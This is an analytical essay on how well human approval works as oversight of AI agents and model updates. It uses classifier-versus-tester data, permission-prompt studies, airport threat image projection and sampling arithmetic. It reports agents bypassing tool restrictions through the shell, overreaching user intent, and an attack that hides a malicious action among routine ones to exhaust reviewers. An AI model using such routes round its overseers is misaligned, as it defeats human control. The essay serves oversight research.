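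The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
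| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught about 5% of the commands that got past the classifier (second row), so the two together would have stopped 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. A person who reviewed only the commands the classifier let through might do better, because they would have fewer to read, or worse, because of automation bias.

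### How much of the failure was fatigue?

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline looks like approval fatigue, but fatigue may not be the main reason people approve dangerous commands, because the testers failed to block about 83% of them even early in a session.

But the early testers were already letting about 83% through. If all the testers had kept to the early rate, they would have blocked about 179 commands instead of 143, so the decline accounts for only about 36 of the 910 wrong approvals (4%). Even among testers who had seen 50 prompts, most of the failures would probably have happened anyway.

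Anthropic doesn't define "early," and people can start to tune out a repeated warning after two or three showings, so the testers may no longer have been fresh by then. Some may also have come with the habit of clicking "approve" from their own work. Still, shorter sessions would not have made these testers good reviewers.

The decline itself is also less certain than it looks. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomised the position of the dangerous command. If sessions lasted a fixed time, testers who approved everything immediately would have got through more prompts than those who read them, so careless testers would be overrepresented in the group with 50 or more prompts. Placing the command at a random point in each tester's session would not fix this, because only testers who got through more than 50 prompts could see it after the 50th. *From Delegation to Action Approval*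 (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), published three months later, still lists declining scrutiny over a session as a hypothesis for future studies.

### Reasons to doubt the 13.6%

The testers had little to lose, because they were not working on their own code and a command that would be disastrous on a company's server can do little harm in a test environment. Some may have noticed the danger and approved the command anyway to get on with the task. But people who know they are in an evaluation are usually more careful, and the commands were meant to be clearly dangerous.

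It is also unclear how much the testers knew about shell commands, and someone who can't read a command can't judge it even when paying attention. The article calls them professional testers, but the caption of its chart, reproduced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), calls them developers.

The biggest gap is the false alarm rate, because a hit rate means little without it. The August article doesn't give this rate for either the human reviewers or the classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, reports it only for an earlier version of the classifier, which wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions taken by agents working for the company's staff.

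There is no figure for how often the testers rejected harmless commands, which would help explain why they failed. Claude Code users in general reject about 3% of prompts. If the testers rejected 3% of harmless commands, their sensitivity (d′) was only about 0.8, meaning they had trouble telling dangerous commands from safe ones. If they rejected 0.1%, it was about 2, the same as the fairly capable reviewer in the earlier calculations, who misses most harmful items because such items are rare. In the first case, the testers would need clearer prompts or more training, and in the second, a stronger reason to say no.

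Finally, Anthropic was announcing the product that won. The test commands were also flagrant, which favors a classifier with written rules against such commands. The March post includes a harder test, with 52 real cases in which an agent had done more than its user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, and with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic concedes in the post that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who checks every action carefully, and the August article still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems, the ones customers depend on. Willison, a programmer who often writes about AI security, accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through.

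These problems could easily have moved the testers' result by 10 or 20 percentage points. They are unlikely to explain a gap of 75.

People can do much better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached and allowed 94.1% of those the task required. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

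Participants had an easier task because there were only 18 actions, more than a third of them were bad, and each prompt described the action in plain language, including any recipient or amount of money. The results depended heavily on the action. Of the 34 participants, 27 stopped the assistant from announcing publicly that the user was travelling, but only four stopped it from phoning the airport to confirm a flight. Some people would want that call, so not every approval was a mistake.

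Fewer prompts did not help in this experiment. In another group, a model handled eight harmless actions itself and passed on the other 10, including all seven bad ones. These participants blocked 53.9% of the bad actions, slightly less than the people who judged all 18. Eighteen prompts are probably too few to wear anyone out, so the experiment can't rule out fatigue over hundreds. But it shows that people can approve many unwanted actions even when prompts are few, clear and often justified.

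### Users reject plans far more often than commands

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in real use. The March post put the figure at 93%. As with overridden medication alerts, a high approval rate may be correct if nearly all the commands are harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts a task, which makes them about 13 times as likely to reject a plan as a command.

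So users are willing to say no. A plan is written in ordinary language, concerns something the user has an opinion about, and arrives before the work begins, when changing direction is easy. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers, of whom 65% said they stepped in when the agent misunderstood the task and 54% when it chose a poor or overcomplicated approach, but only 34% when it was about to run a risky command.

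This also limits what the 39% can show. Many plans probably deserve rejection because they aren't what the user had in mind, so a plan may be far more likely to be bad than a command. A developer who rejects a plan for being too complicated might still overlook a line about deleting a database. Nobody appears to have hidden a dangerous step in a plan to see how many users notice.

Logs of real sessions also show that users pay attention to results. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers had agreed to share. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent or objected to its work in about half of all turns. The rate was similar when the agent wrote nearly all the code.

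As people gain experience, they seem to move from approving actions in advance to watching and interrupting. New Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions do so in more than 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The experienced users also interrupt more often, at about 9% of the agent's work steps compared with about 5% for new users. Watching may use attention better when an agent goes off course slowly, but it can't stop a command that deletes a folder in a fraction of a second.

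Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 62% of users had either switched permission checks off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Some users had written a rule that allowed any shell command. Many more had allowed any Python program, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can also delete or send files.

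*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 107 software practitioners, in which 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved them by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that the prompts defeated the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

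Being careful in general doesn't seem to stop people from approving agents' actions without a close look. Of the developers who told Wu and colleagues that they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action this way, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to do so than those who did not (70% versus 43%). This gap remained after the analysis controlled for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may hear about more incidents.

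Wu and colleagues suggest that reviewing permission prompts places different demands on developers than reviewing finished code. To answer a prompt, developers must predict what an action will do while they are in the middle of another task, and the effect may never appear in the code. Developers who inspected the changed lines of code were less likely to wave through four risky types of action, including destructive commands, so careful habits may partly carry over.

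### Did manual approval lead to more harm?

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode also did better at every other level of severity.

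These are shares of flagged sessions, so a lower share doesn't necessarily mean a safer mode. Suppose people ran the same number of sessions in each mode, and 63 in each ended in serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, although both modes were equally dangerous. The article doesn't report how many sessions were flagged in each mode, or how many there were in total.

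Users also chose the mode themselves. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all his own coding but returns to manual approval for work that affects other teams. If others do the same, manual sessions contain more of the work that can go badly wrong. But people may also use auto mode for long tasks that give an agent more chances to do damage, which could bias the comparison in the opposite direction. Many users have also told the software to stop asking about whole classes of commands, so some harmful actions in "manual" sessions may never have produced a prompt. The comparison gives some reassurance that auto mode didn't cause a disaster, but it is weak evidence about how well people review an agent's requests.

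### Prompts that hide what will happen

Even a rested and motivated reader would miss some dangerous commands. Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files, published between February 2024 and March 2026. The reports covered confirmed damage, demonstrated attacks and weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. Problems with human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt lacked information users needed to decide. Some reports involved both.

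Permission prompts can be hard to read even when the request is simple. When a user asked OpenAI's agent Codex to replace one word in a file, the prompt showed a line of code that checked whether the file existed, printed an error if it did not, made the replacement and then searched for both words. The prompt also offered to stop asking about the editing command in future. It can also be hard to tell what a short command will do. A request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but the script may contain anything. If a project depends on a malicious package, an ordinary build command can read the user's login keys, and the prompt will show only the build command.

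Rejecting an action may not prevent it either. In 77 reports, agents could get around a restriction on their built-in tools by using the shell, for instance to delete a file that the built-in tool would not. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let users distinguish rejecting one action from ruling out a whole approach. Rejecting a plan at least makes clear what the user objects to.

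The 290 reports can't show how often prompts fail, because people complain publicly when an agent wipes their drive but rarely report that a prompt helped them prevent it. The reports do show that the number of prompts is only part of the problem, since someone who saw a single prompt a day could still approve the malicious build.

### Commands and model updates

A person approving model updates would have some advantages over these users, because review would be their job rather than an interruption to it, and they could spend hours on each decision instead of seconds. They would also make fewer decisions. Claude Code users may face dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, while a five-hour cycle produces four or five checkpoints a day. At that rate, a reviewer would take more than ten days to reach the 50 prompts after which the testers did worst, so the fall from 17% to 5% may tell us little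 about checkpoint review.

The low starting point is more worrying, because an approver has worse evidence about a checkpoint than a user has about a command. A user who understands a command can check whether it fits the task they set. A new set of weights changes how the model responds to millions of future requests, and the approver hasn't asked for any particular change to compare it with. The testers mostly failed to stop commands whose danger was supposed to be plain from the text. An approver would have to infer the danger from test scores and sample answers, much as a user has to guess what a setup script contains.

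Many developers approve an AI agent's requests without checking them, even though a bad command could destroy their own files. A bad model checkpoint, by contrast, would mostly harm people the approver never meets.

Stored memories are much closer to commands. They are short, readable and frequent, and users would probably have to approve them while doing something else. If a company asked users to confirm every memory a model saved, they would probably treat the requests much as they treat permission prompts.

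## How can a real approval be told from a rubber stamp?

A high approval rate for model updates is weak evidence of rubber-stamping, as are the high override rates for medication alerts and the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts. If 1% of updates are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of updates, while someone who never looks approves 100%. At one update per working day, a reviewer would see about 62 updates in three months, with a 54% chance that none of them was harmful. In that case, a perfect reviewer would approve them all, just as a rubber-stamper would. A lower approval rate wouldn't prove that the reviewer was paying attention, since a reviewer can reject a few updates at random.

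### Review times and second opinions

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest measuring how long reviewers take. Attention may be fading if reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or if complicated items take no longer than simple ones. They did not test these measures, but very short reviews are clearly informative, since someone who approves a 40-page report in ten seconds has not read it.

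Longer reviews are harder to interpret, because a reviewer can leave a page open and do something else. A reviewer may also speed up through practice, like the crowd workers who got faster at checking answers without losing accuracy. And reviewers who know the company is timing them can wait before they click. Mitchell and colleagues recognise this danger, and warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance that managers could use for other purposes.

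It isn't obvious which model updates should count as complicated, since the size of a change in the weights is a poor guide to its effect. A company could instead check whether reviewers look beyond the summary page when a test result is odd. This resembles another proposal by Mitchell and colleagues, to track whether people ask for more information when the stakes rise.

A company could also have a second person re-examine approved updates and count the reversals, but few approved updates are harmful. Suppose there are 250 updates a year and 1% are harmful. Over two years, a reviewer who catches 80% of harmful updates would approve about one, and a rubber-stamper would approve all five. A second reviewer who re-examined every approval and caught 80% of these mistakes would find about one in the first case and four in the second. Chance could easily hide a difference between such small numbers.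 A reversal also doesn't prove that the first reviewer was careless, given that METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that had already passed review.

Two people could review the same updates without seeing each other's verdicts. The overlap between the harmful updates they catch can then be used to estimate how many they both missed, much as ecologists estimate the size of animal populations. Suppose reviewer A catches six harmful updates, reviewer B catches five, and three of these are the same. A caught three of B's five, which suggests that A catches about 60% of harmful updates. If A's six are 60% of the total, there were about ten, and both reviewers missed about two. How often the reviewers agree is almost useless as a measure, because two people who each reject a random 2% of updates will agree about 96% of the time.

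This calculation assumes that A and B miss things independently. Two people reading the same test scores will probably miss the same faults, which makes both of them look better than they are. If 1% of updates are harmful, collecting ten harmful ones would also take about 1,000 updates, or four years at one update per working day.

### Fake bombs in real luggage

Real threats are rare at airports, so airports test screeners with fake ones. A system called threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray images of passengers' bags, usually in 1–4% of them. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it inserted one. If it did, the screener examines the image again without the fake. If not, someone searches the bag.

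In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Some fakes are much harder to spot than others, so a screener's score on a handful of them is largely luck. In the earlier part of the study, about 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variance in scores reflected real differences between screeners. Buser and colleagues consider that adequate for comparing groups, but recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for an individual. Reaching 0.8 took an average of 214 tests.

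Airport screeners who score higher on fake threats also tend to be better at finding real ones. Screeners found 79% of the real prohibited items that people tried to get past them in 1,184 covert tests. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on the fakes had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found a larger share of the fakes than of the real items, so an airport shouldn't expect someone who scores 90% on fakes to catch 90% of real threats.

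This may be partly because some fakes look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 professional screeners search images from a large European airport for *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*. In about one fake in six, the threat lay at an unnatural angle to the other items, which made it easier to find. The researchers estimated that without this flaw, the airport's miss rate would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

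It is less clear whether planted threats make screeners better at finding real ones. They are supposed to help by making threats less rare and giving screeners regular feedback. Hit rates on the fakes rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had got to know the images. Neither study compared these screeners with others who saw no fakes. Planting can also backfire, because screeners who only encounter fake threats may assume that a bag is safe once the system reports that it didn't plant anything. A reviewer of model updates could make the same mistake after learning that a suspicious update was not a test.

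### A hundred planted updates

If a reviewer's true hit rate is *h* and the company plants *n* harmful updates, the measured hit rate will usually (95% of the time) be within about 1.96 × √(*h*(1 − *h*)/*n*) of the true one. With 100 planted updates, the margin is 10 percentage points for a reviewer who catches half of them and 8 points for one who catches 80%. The time needed to plant 100 depends on how many items the reviewer sees:

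| Reviewer's work | Items reviewed per year | Planted items per year | Time to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average screener in Buser's study | about 24,000 | about 690 | under 8 weeks |
| One update every five hours, one in 20 planted | about 1,750 | about 88 | 14 months |
| One update per working day, one in 20 planted | 250 | 12.5 | 8 years |
| One update a month, one in 20 planted | 12 | 0.6 | 167 years |

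The second row assumes one person reviews every update, day and night. If four people shared the work equally, measuring each person's hit rate would take more than four years, though the company would know the team's average after 14 months.

Catching a reviewer who never looks takes much less time. A reviewer with an 80% hit rate would miss three planted updates in a row less than 1% of the time, so three straight misses would be strong evidence of a problem. At one update per working day, planting three would take about three months. Ten planted updates, or about ten months, would usually be enough to distinguish a hit rate of 80% from one of 40%. With a pass mark of seven out of ten, the better reviewer would pass 88% of the time and the worse one 5%. But a decline from 80% to 70% could go unnoticed for years.

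The company could get results sooner by planting more updates. If it added one fake for every real update, planting 100 would take about five months, but the reviewer would have twice as much to read and would expect to find problems. The hit rate would probably overstate how well the reviewer normally does, since people miss fewer targets when targets are common.

Even if only one item in 20 is a planted fake, the share of harmful items in the queue rises from 1% to about 6%. By the earlier formula, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who weighs both kinds of error equally should then catch 35% of harmful updates instead of 10%, and reject 0.9% of harmless ones instead of 0.05%. So planting may be worthwhile even if the scores are imprecise, as long as reviewers mind missing a fake as much as missing a real harmful update.

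A convincing bad update is also harder to make than a picture of a bomb. A company could reuse an old checkpoint with a known fault, such as Composer's invalid tool calls, but it would have few of these and reviewers would soon recognise them. It could train a faulty model on purpose, but that costs money and covers only faults that somebody has thought of. Or it could change the numbers on the reviewer's screen, much as Anthropic changed the displayed commands in its experiment. But a diligent reviewer who tested the model directly would find nothing wrong and might approve it, and the company would count that as a miss.

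Approvals of major releases are the hardest to audit, even though one major release may affect more people than a hundred small updates. No company can plant enough fake major releases to measure how well anyone reviews them, so it can only check whether the reviewer had enough time, evidence and authority to reject the release.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

Sometimes the time spent on a review is enough on its own to show that the review was nominal. In many US states, a doctor who works for a health insurer must review a claim before the insurer can reject it on medical grounds. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours altogether. At ten minutes per claim, the same reviews would have occupied about 150 doctors full time for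 those two months.

The process is called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software checks whether the patient's diagnosis is one for which Cigna considers the test or treatment necessary. If it isn't, the claim goes to a doctor for rejection. Former employees told ProPublica that doctors signed the rejections in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said that signing 50 took about 10 seconds. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many such cases they had handled.

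One rejected claim was for a $350 vitamin D test that had found a deficiency in Nick van Terheyden. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the rejection because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer then ruled the test necessary, and Cigna paid. A company that measures reversals should choose the second reviewer carefully. It also can't wait for complaints, since Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal.

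Cigna (2023) said in July that the media had misrepresented a process for speeding up payments. In a fuller reply, Cigna said that it used PxDx for only about 50 low-cost procedures, that the software automatically paid 94% of these claims, and that medical directors reviewed those with mismatched codes. It added that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care, and that doctors could resubmit a claim with a corrected code. These points make the harm look smaller, but the 94% figure describes what the software did, and Cigna didn't say in that reply how long doctors spent on the other 6%.

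Patients sued Cigna. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that the judge dismissed some of their claims but let others proceed. The insurance plan required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary, and the judge refused to read this as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He was deciding only whether the complaint was plausible at that stage. Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an algorithm. The two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). They proposed a schedule that would have them arguing until March 2027 over whether the case can become a class action.

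### What the law counts as human involvement

European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person, which gives organisations a reason to add a nominal reviewer. In draft guidelines in 2017, the EU's data protection authorities warned that nobody can escape the rule by "fabricating human involvement" (quoted in Privacy International, 2017). According to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, the guidelines required the review to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needed the authority and competence to change the decision, and had to consider all the relevant data.

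Later guidance is similar. The Dutch regulator wants reviewers to consider relevant factors that the algorithm didn't take into account, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. The law firm Stevens & Bolton explains that the British regulator's draft guidance, ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), doesn't accept rubber-stamping and requires the reviewer to understand the basis of the machine's output and be able to override it. The ICO (2026) noted in May that organisations apply the idea of meaningful review inconsistently.

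These rules concern decisions about individuals, so they would not normally cover the approval of a model update, but they are still a useful checklist. If the former employees are right, Cigna's doctors did not meet the requirement to consider all the relevant data, and someone who approves a checkpoint from test scores alone might not meet it either. But none of these conditions measures the hit rate, so a reviewer could have full authority, good training and a complete file and still miss nearly every problem.

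The EU's AI Act has the same weakness. *Article 14*, its rule on human oversight, doesn't require a person to approve each update, or a company to show that its overseers catch anything. The European Commission's current text requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

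Companies also have more time to comply than they expected. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit assessment were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but National Law Review reported that an amendment postponing them took effect six days earlier. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the high-risk rules now apply from December 2, 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products apply from August 2, 2028.

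### Does a nominal reviewer do harm?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight tend to assume abilities that people don't have. An agency can then defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it, so the rule makes the algorithm easier to adopt without making it safer. Green wanted agencies to show that the oversight works before relying on it.

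Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, is more concerned about what happens to the reviewer. She coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009, when the autopilot switched itself off and years of automated flying had left the pilots poorly prepared for the situation. An approver of model updates could easily end up in a similar position. When harm is rare, even a capable approver may catch only 10% of harmful updates, and they would be on record as having approved the rest.

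Green's worry about false assurance is serious because a weak reviewer adds so little protection. Suppose automated tests stop 90% of harmful updates and a person catches 5% of the rest, about the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught commands that got past the classifier. Together they stop 90.5%. If the company feels reassured and lets its tests weaken until they stop only 89%, the total falls to about 89.6%, less than the original tests stopped without a reviewer. Nobody seems to have measured how often companies let their tests weaken for this reason.

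Mitchell and colleagues describe a further possible risk, though they did not observe it. Tired reviewers may approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, and if a company trains its AI on those approvals, the AI could learn to produce more of it.

Still, a signature is worth keeping, partly because it leaves a record. Journalists could work out how fast Cigna's doctors were deciding because the company had counted the cases under each doctor's name. The patients who sued rely on the plan's requirement that a medical director make the decision, and a fully automatic process might have left them with less to challenge. A signature also gives users and colleagues a named person to question.

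Most importantly, the person who signs may have the power to stop an update. That power can be valuable even if they notice nothing on the approval screen, because they can act on later complaints and restore an earlier checkpoint. But they need to be able to do so without permission from someone who wants the update released.

None of these benefits depends on how often the reviewer catches bad updates, so a company can keep the signature without treating it as a safety test. The signer should then be someone who controls how often updates go out and what evidence reviewers see. If a junior reviewer signs instead, the company still gets its record, but the reviewer takes the blame for a pace that somebody else chose.

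## How many updates can a team of reviewers read?

A company that updates its model every five hours could afford to hire people to read some of the data behind every update. On optimistic assumptions, ten full-time reviewers would be enough. But a sample small enough for them to read can easily miss a fault that occurs hundreds of thousands of times a day.

### Reading everything, or reading a sample

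Nobody can read all of the data. Cursor collects billions of tokens per cycle, according to Jackson and colleagues. A billion tokens is about 750 million words, which would take one person 50,000 hours to read at 250 words a minute, a normal speed for easy prose. To finish each billion in five hours, 10,000 people would have to read without a break.

Suppose instead that reviewers read 500 randomly chosen interactions per update for a minute each, which takes 8.3 hours. Suppose also that a full-time reviewer can read attentively for 120 hours in a 30-day month, or a little under six hours per working day.

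| Update rate | Updates in 30 days | Hours of reading at one minute per item | Reviewers at one minute per item | Reviewers at 20 minutes per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 1 | 8.3 | 0.07 | 1.4 |
| Daily | 30 | 250 | 2.1 | 42 |
| Every five hours | 144 | 1,200 | 10 | 200 |

The weakest assumption is that one minute per item is enough, since a person can read only about 250 words in that time. That covers a short chat but usually not an agent's work on a codebase. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 accepts up to 200,000 tokens of input, which would take a person ten hours to read. Most sessions are presumably far shorter, so the last column allows 20 minutes per item, or about 5,000 words. Even a team of 200 reviewers would be small compared with the thousands of moderators TikTok has for the EU.

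A company wouldn't need more reviewers just because it gained users, since how much a random sample can reveal depends almost entirely on its size. It would need more if it released updates more often or if the outputs got longer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) defines the workload as *V* × *L*, where *V* is the number of outputs to review in a given period and *L* is the time each one takes. A company that doubled its update rate while each output took 50% longer to review would therefore triple its workload.

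### Why ten reviewers would fall behind

Ten reviewers with 120 hours each have exactly the 1,200 hours that the five-hour cycle requires, so they could never catch up after a slow day. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, treats requests for human review as a queue in which requests arrive at random and some take longer to review than others. The expected wait gets long well before the work reaches the team's capacity, and at capacity it grows without limit. In the simplest case, with one reviewer who is busy 80% of the time, the average request waits four times as long as an average review takes. At 95%, it waits 19 times as long. Model updates that arrive on a schedule would wait less, but reviewers would still need some spare time.

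If the model learns from its own recent use, training has to wait for the reviewers, so slow review lengthens the cycle instead of creating a backlog. One person reading for 8.3 hours would stretch a five-hour cycle to more than 13 hours, even if they never slept. To keep the delay to about an hour, the company would need nine people ready to read at any time of day or night. If each is on duty for 160 hours a month, that takes about 40 people, who would spend roughly one hour in six of their time on duty reading and could do other work in between.

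A company also has to decide what happens when no reviewer is free. In *SARC*, an action that nobody can review while it is still reversible counts as refused. For a model update, this would mean keeping the previous checkpoint, which is usually easy and safe. If the company releases updates anyway, most of the unreviewed ones will go out when its reviewers are busiest.

### What 500 items can reveal

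A team that reads 500 interactions and finds nothing wrong has learned something, but not that the fault rate is zero. Suppose a fault occurs in a share *f* of interactions. The chance that *n* random interactions all lack it is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the team needs (1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *f*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *f* is small, ln(1 − *f*) is very close to −*f*, so

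*n* ≈ 3/*f*

This is the rule of three, which Cook (2010) derives the same way in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*. It is best known in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise conclude that a technique is safe because none of their patients has had a complication. After 100 operations without one, a surgeon can be 95% confident only that the risk is below about 3%.

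By the same rule, a sample of 500 will probably reveal a fault that occurs in more than 0.6% of interactions. If people use the model 100 million times a day, a fault just below this limit could affect almost 600,000 interactions a day. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 interactions has only a 39% chance of appearing in the sample.

This assumes that reviewers recognise every faulty item they see. If they catch only a share *h* of them, the chance that an item is both faulty and noticed is *f* × *h*, so the number of items needed rises to 3/(*f* × *h*). At the 13.6% hit rate of Anthropic's testers, reviewers who read 500 items will probably notice only faults that occur in more than about 4.4% of interactions.

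| Fault occurs once in | Items needed by a perfect reader | Reading time at one minute each | Items needed at a hit rate of 13.6% | Reading time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 interactions | 300 | 5 hours | 2,200 | 37 hours |
| 1,000 interactions | 3,000 | 50 hours | 22,000 | 370 hours |
| 10,000 interactions | 30,000 | 500 hours | 220,000 | 3,700 hours |
| 1 million interactions | 3 million | 50,000 hours | 22 million | 370,000 hours |

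The 13.6% figure may be too low for people whose main job is review. But the formula may also be too optimistic, because it treats each faulty item as a fresh chance of detection, and someone who doesn't recognise a certain fault the first time may not recognise it the tenth time either. If 13.6% of readers can spot the fault and the rest never will, giving one reader more items can't raise the chance of detection above 13.6%. Adding readers would help, but it would take 21 of them to have a 95% chance that at least one could spot it. Anthropic's experiment can't show how much repeated chances help, because each tester saw only one dangerous command.

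Some important faults are so rare that none of these samples would be likely to include one. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reports that Anthropic went through about 481 million transcripts to identify four cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet. If each evaluation produced 1,000 relevant transcripts, they made up about one in 120,000, and a random sample of 500 would have had a 0.4% chance of including any. Reading all 481 million at a minute each would have taken eight million hours, so Anthropic presumably used software.

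The rule of three also applies only to faults that a reader can recognise from a single example. Composer's fault was asking clarifying questions too often, so reviewers would have had to count the questions in samples from two versions. If the share of replies with a question rose from 10% to 12%, reviewers would need about 3,800 replies from each version to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. In two samples of 500, chance alone often produces a two-point difference. Software that counts questions in millions of replies would detect the rise easily.

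Samples become more useful if a fault persists from one update to the next. With daily updates, a team that reads 500 items per update will have read 15,000 after 30 days, enough for reviewers who miss nothing to find a fault that occurs in 0.02% of interactions. But by then users may have been exposed to the fault for a month, and reviewers will have approved up to 30 versions that had it.

### A glance at every interaction

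In principle, reviewers could separately approve each change to a model that saves memories or adjusts its weights after every interaction. If there were 100 million interactions a day and reviewers glanced at each change for ten seconds, they would spend about 278,000 hours a day on review. If each person could review attentively for six hours a day, about 46,000 people would have to work every day of the week. If they worked 120 hours a month, like the reviewers above, the company would need to employ nearly 70,000.

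People in Yan's experiment spent about ten seconds on each of only 18 decisions, and they let 40% of the overreaching actions through. Reviewers who see thousands of interactions a day, nearly all of them harmless, would probably do worse.

### Can more review make things less safe?

If reviewers tire, sending them more items might lead them to catch fewer dangerous ones. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this for a coding agent. A software guard gives each action a risk score, lets the low-scoring actions run, and escalates the rest to a person. The chance that the person catches a dangerous action depends on ℓ, the number of reviews so far:

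r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews before reliability starts to fall. The slope is how much reliability drops with each further review, and r_min is the lowest reliability can go. Turan sets the slope at 0.02 and r_min at 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, 90% at the 30th, 50% at the 50th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

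Turan applied this formula to 125 agent actions, 83 of which he had labelled as needing approval or too dangerous to allow. The escalation rate is the share of actions that the guard sends to the reviewer.

| Capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions that pass at that rate | Dangerous actions that pass if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
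| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A guard that escalates too little lets dangerous actions run without review, but one that escalates too much uses up the reviewer's attention on harmless actions before the dangerous ones arrive. An attacker could exploit this by hiding a malicious action among routine ones. If the reviewer has a capacity of 25 and the guard escalates 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions are enough to give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. A guard that escalates only 26% of routine actions starts to fail at about 100 harmless actions.

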